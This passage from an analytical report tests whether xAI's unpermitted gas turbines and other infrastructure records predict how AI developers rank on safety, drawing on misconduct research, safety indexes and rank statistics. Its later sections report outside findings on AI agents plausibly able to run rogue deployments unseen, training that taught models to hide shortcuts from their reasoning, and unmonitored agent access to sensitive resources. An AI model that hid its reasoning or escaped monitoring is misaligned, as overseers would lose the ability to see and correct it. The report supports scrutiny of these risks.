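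Researchers try to correct for uneven detection. Kedia and colleagues controlled for each company's size and industry. SEC officials also told them that the agency found misreporting mainly through whistleblower tips and didn't use a database of other federal violations. Raghunandan read every investor lawsuit in his sample, and none mentioned a wage case. Uneven detection is harder to rule out at the paper mills, because regulators have good reason to inspect a plant more often after finding a violation there.

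For AI developers, detection may be the most serious problem of the three. Environmental groups have repeatedly flown over xAI's turbines. Other developers' gas plants are mostly unfinished, and some are remote, so outsiders have examined them less closely. Reporters also have good reason to write about anything Musk does, which probably draws more attention to Grok's failures too. Outsiders could therefore find more of both kinds of shortcut at xAI even if its rivals were no better.

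Uneven detection can also hide a link between the two kinds of misconduct. Inspectors visit factories, but no regulator routinely checks whether AI developers ran the safety tests they planned. A company could neglect both pollution controls and safety testing for years and have a record of only the pollution violations.

### What happens after a company gets caught

Raghunandan's results give little reason to expect that xAI would become more careful in general if the NAACP won its case. Companies caught underpaying workers were about 16 percentage points less likely to do it in the next three years, so enforcement worked, but only locally. Those caught in their headquarters state were about 25 points less likely to do it there again, with no detectable improvement in other states.

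Gray and Shadbegian found that paper mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. A big company can presumably ignore another inspection easily.

A victory in Mississippi might therefore lead xAI to get air permits there. It could also make the company more careful about permits in other states, because they would find a federal ruling on turbines hard to ignore. But nothing in these results suggests that it would improve the company's safety tests. If the penalties put more pressure on xAI's finances, its testing could get slightly worse.

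### A few huge companies and very rare disasters

Even a real link might be useless for predicting what five companies will do. Kedia and colleagues needed tens of thousands of firm-years to find one. At the rate in their sample, one of the five companies would have a year of misreporting that the SEC acted on about once every 24 years. If a bad record raised the rate by 25%, this would happen about once every 19 years, a difference too small to notice by watching five companies.

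Size and growth probably matter too. The companies with violations in that study were larger and faster-growing than those with clean records, which makes them a little like the leading AI developers. But they were also older, whereas xAI was founded in 2023, and their violations tended to come in years when they were growing more slowly. A young company doubling in size doesn't yet have a five-year record, and many of its employees are new. They could pick up bad habits quickly, but a new manager could also change those habits more easily than at a company that has had them for 40 years.

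Most of the misconduct in these studies was also minor. In Raghunandan's sample, the typical penalty for wage theft was about $12,000 for each year a company stole wages. People who worry about AI safety mostly worry about accidents that could kill a great many people. No such accident has happened, so nobody can test statistically whether wage theft predicts one.

Hill and Shapira (2026), in *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture*, argue that bad culture was at the root of Volkswagen's emissions cheating, the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max and the fake accounts at Wells Fargo. They write that companies in such cases have a well-funded compliance program, a well-constituted board and a carefully written code of ethics. A 1987 study, cited by Kedia and colleagues, likewise found little or no connection between the content of 212 companies' ethics codes and whether the companies broke the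 law. An AI developer's published safety promises may also be a poor guide to its conduct.

Famous failures are hard to learn from because almost anything that came before them looks like a warning in hindsight. In 2016 Boeing told white-collar employees to get their work done without paid overtime, and the 737 Max entered service the following year. But many other companies have cut overtime without going on to make a dangerous product.

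Two disasters in April 2010 followed very different visible safety records. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people, and 15 days later the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, drilling for BP, blew up and killed 11. Government investigators partly blamed cost cutting for both. Federal inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in the previous year. But the oil rig had gone seven years without an accident that made a worker miss work, and managers were on board that day to congratulate the crew.

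BP had received a more relevant warning five years earlier, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of ordinary injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so preventing them doesn't necessarily prevent explosions. Getting permits for turbines has even less in common with making AI models safe, so a developer's past trouble with its models is a better warning about AI safety than past trouble with its power plants.

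## Whether developers' safety records match their infrastructure records

Of the five leading American developers, xAI has both the worst record on air permits and the lowest safety grade, which fits the carry-over argument. The other four fit it less well. Anthropic has the highest safety grade, yet it rents computing that xAI's unpermitted turbines help to power, and it plans to use more on-site gas than any of the others except OpenAI.

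### How the safety ratings work

The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

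No company scored above a C+. The index lists OpenAI's grade as both C and C+ because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

Other ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on matters such as how they assess risks and prevent misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures only what companies disclose. Most of the table's scores for that index come from a summary by Aigazine.

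| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | 14 |

Anthropic comes first and xAI last in every column. Each of the other orders differs from the institute's by only one swap of adjacent developers.

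xAI hasn't always been last. It scored 1.23 to Meta's 1.06 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that July, and it was still ahead of Meta in December, according to Fortune (2025). By then it had been running turbines without permits for more than a year. Its safety rank fell only in 2026, after a scandal over images made by Grok and after it failed to return the institute's survey for the first time.

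### What the grades reward

These ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A developer that tests carefully but publishes little about it will look much like one that doesn't test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify that a particular model is safe to use.

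In the "current harms" area, which is supposed to cover results rather than promises, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google each got a C, Meta got a D- and xAI got an F. Apart from the tie, this is the same order as in the overall grades. Averaging the five areas other than information sharing also gives the same order. Disclosure therefore doesn't explain the whole ranking, although most of the remaining areas also rely on company documents.

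xAI's F for current harms came with criticism of what Grok had done. In early 2026 people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including minors. One expert cited reports of "mass generation" of child sexual abuse material. As with the turbines, the people harmed were mostly strangers to xAI, not customers it might lose.

xAI's safety framework is weakest on precautions. Stelling and colleagues gave it 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google and close to Anthropic's 26%. For the measures that would reduce those risks, xAI got 5%, while Google got 27% and Anthropic 41%. So xAI describes the dangers about as well as its rivals do but commits itself to very little. The Future of Life Institute reported that it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

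A draft of that framework set specific limits on how capable a model could be in certain dangerous areas. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its hacking abilities exceeded the draft's limits. The final version, published in August, dropped the limits. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model or system card, although it had promised to share its test results. The draft wasn't binding, so xAI broke no rule by changing it, but removing a limit that a product has already exceeded is not reassuring.

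In xAI's favor, it agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department test its models before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026).

Anthropic's lead on frameworks is small and may no longer hold. Stelling and colleagues scored its May 2025 framework only one point above OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one that weakened its promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous.

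### What companies did when safety was costly

Accepting a loss for the sake of safety is better evidence of a company's priorities than publishing a policy. The two clearest recent examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Some of the searches cost less than $50. The restriction probably cost Anthropic revenue, since many customers would have paid for the model. But Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, about two months later. It was also short of computing power that spring, so it might have struggled to serve many more customers anyway.

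Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's panel still criticized the company's military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the model.

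According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released a successor in November, so the decision set the company back about a month. A month matters in this industry, but waiting for a permit in Southaven would have delayed xAI by about six.

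By mid-October OpenAI had also published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. These cases are hard to score because they show both that something went wrong at OpenAI and that the company looked for problems and reported them. A rating that counted known incidents would penalize OpenAI for disclosing them. All of this came too late for the institute's July grades.

### What outside reviewers found

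The nonprofit METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. xAI did not take part.

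METR's later work on Anthropic shows why even the top-rated company got only a C+. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against its intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

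The risk report discloses some lapses. One heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is about agents that had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring or restricting them. Another is about training that put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Google disclosed a similar accident in October 2026, in which it mistakenly penalized a model's reasoning during training. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

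In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

Anthropic let METR see a great deal for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. That may well be true, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's summary.

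Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking between December and July, partly because its framework describes risks in more detail. But the panel criticized it for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging the company. Silencing former employees could make Meta's record look better than it is.

### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all pledged in some form to stop development if their models approached certain danger levels. All four have since weakened or dropped those pledges, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Some of the new policies depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival behaves less carefully.

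These changes are better evidence of race dynamics than the companies' use of turbines, because the companies connect their precautions to their competitors' behavior. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme", as quoted on the Future of Life Institute's website.

The companies can reasonably argue that if one careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But a pledge that lapses whenever a competitor is careless offers the least protection when competition is fiercest. The four highest-rated developers also all did much the same thing, which makes it harder to learn anything about a particular company.

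### Ranking the same companies on infrastructure

Several reasonable ways to rank the five developers on infrastructure give very different results. The table compares four of these rankings with the institute's safety ranking. The last row gives the rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Developer | Safety rank | Own air permits | Air permits, counting rented sites | On-site gas running, June 2026 | On-site gas planned |
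|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Tied for 1st | 4th | None known | 2.5 GW |
| OpenAI | 2 | Tied for 1st | Tied for 1st | 0.36 GW | 6.0 GW |
| Google | 3 | Tied for 1st | 3rd | None known | 1.8 GW |
| Meta | 4 | Tied for 1st | Tied for 1st | None known | 0.75 GW |
| xAI | 5 | 5th | 5th | About 1.5 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Correlation with safety rank | | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

xAI ranks last on permits for its own plants, and the other developers tie because none of them is known to have run a plant without a permit. If customers are also held responsible, Anthropic and Google drop because they rent from SpaceX, and Anthropic falls below Google because it rents more. The correlation between this ranking and the developers' safety records then nearly disappears.

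Pollution is harder to rank because no published figures cover all five companies' emissions in the same way. The capacity of their on-site gas plants is a rough substitute. For most of the companies, the planned figure is the total for their main known projects. Anthropic's is the Better Data Center Project's estimate for 2028, and xAI's covers only its permanent Southaven plant. The planned figures exclude Meta's small generators in El Paso and xAI's 15 permitted turbines in Memphis.

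By that measure, the companies with the best safety grades plan the most gas. The most likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic have many paying customers, so they need a lot of electricity and can afford a lot of safety researchers. The result depends on what counts as on-site. Adding the utility plants that will serve Meta's Louisiana campus would put Meta at about 3 gigawatts and weaken the correlation to −0.5. OpenAI's total includes 2.45 gigawatts of low-NOx fuel cells.

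Anthropic therefore ties for first or comes fourth, depending on whether a company is responsible for the power supplied to the computers it rents. xAI's rank varies less. It comes last on permits and on gas plants already running, but second best on planned gas, because its temporary turbines are due to be removed and its rivals' biggest plants haven't been built.

### What five companies can prove

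Even a strong correlation would mean little with only five companies. If infrastructure and safety were unrelated, so that the infrastructure ranking was random, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders of the companies would be equally likely.

Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the safety order exactly and one reverses it exactly. A two-sided test counts both, because a perfect reversal would be just as surprising as a perfect match. The probability of getting either by luck is 2 in 120, or 1.7%, which is below the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

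The next-closest orders have one pair of neighbors swapped. Four are one swap from the perfect match and four are one swap from the perfect reversal. Including the two perfect orders, the chance of a result at least this close rises to 10 in 120, or 8.3%, which is too high to pass the test. The safety ratings already differ from each other by a swap, so whether a ranking of data centers passed could depend on which safety rating was used.

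The −0.8 correlation for planned gas doesn't pass either, because 16 of the 120 possible orders (13%) are at least that close to a perfect match or reversal.

The permit ranking's +0.7 is even weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking only separates xAI from the other companies. If safety grades were unrelated to permits, xAI would still get the lowest grade by chance one time in five.

Trying many rankings makes a lucky match more likely. Someone who compared a dozen unrelated pairs of rankings would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one perfect match or reversal. The chance is lower here because the safety ratings in the first table aren't independent, but reporting only the best match would still be tempting.

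Studying more companies would help, but researchers would need about 85 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation if its true value were 0.3. The links between different kinds of misconduct in other industries were mostly weaker than that. There aren't 85 leading AI developers, and adding smaller ones would bring in companies that don't build power plants.

### Other reasons the records might match

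xAI could be last on both lists for reasons that have nothing to do with a general willingness to cut corners. It was founded in 2023 and is the youngest of the five. It had less time to build a safety team, and it started too late to wait years for a grid connection. Age can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic is only about two years older and has the best safety grade.

Anthropic has mostly rented data centers, so its clean record may also partly reflect how few chances it has had to break permit rules. The comparison will become fairer if Anthropic runs the gas generators it has agreed to buy.

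How much a company discloses affects both its safety record and its infrastructure record. A company that publishes long system cards might also announce its power plans early, which would raise its safety grade and its apparent gas use. The transparency index mixes the two subjects, because it gives points for disclosing energy use, emissions and water use. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models, so those points don't affect how the four compare, but they could in future editions.

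Pollution from xAI's turbines was national news, and a panelist who had read about it might judge an ambiguous safety document more harshly, even though none of the institute's 37 indicators covers pollution. The institute lists environmental costs among the harms that its index doesn't capture well. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this bias. The institute could test for it by asking a second panel to grade the same evidence with the company names removed, although experts would probably recognize most of the companies.

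With only five companies, no statistical method can separate these explanations from one another.

### Records that would give a better test

The most useful evidence would be about individual model releases. For each release, a developer could record when the testers received the finished model, how many people tested it, which planned tests they dropped, and when the model went on sale. It could also record every objection to the release and who overruled it. The developer would need to date each entry and write it at the time, because people remember a decision differently once they know how it turned out.

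Some gaps are already visible. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, so disclosing how often they have done so would be more informative than publishing more policy text. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The length of that period in days would show whether it was short enough to be harmless.

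If five developers each released ten models a year, three years of records would cover 150 releases. These would be less informative than records from 150 companies, because releases from the same company aren't independent. But researchers could compare each developer with itself over time, checking whether its testing got shorter after a rival released a better model and in months when it was rushing to start a power plant. A company's age and general attitude to disclosure would matter much less here than in a comparison between companies, because they change slowly.

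Laws may produce some of this information. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. Auditors could read the full records in private and publish only the numbers of testing days, testers and overruled objections, which wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.
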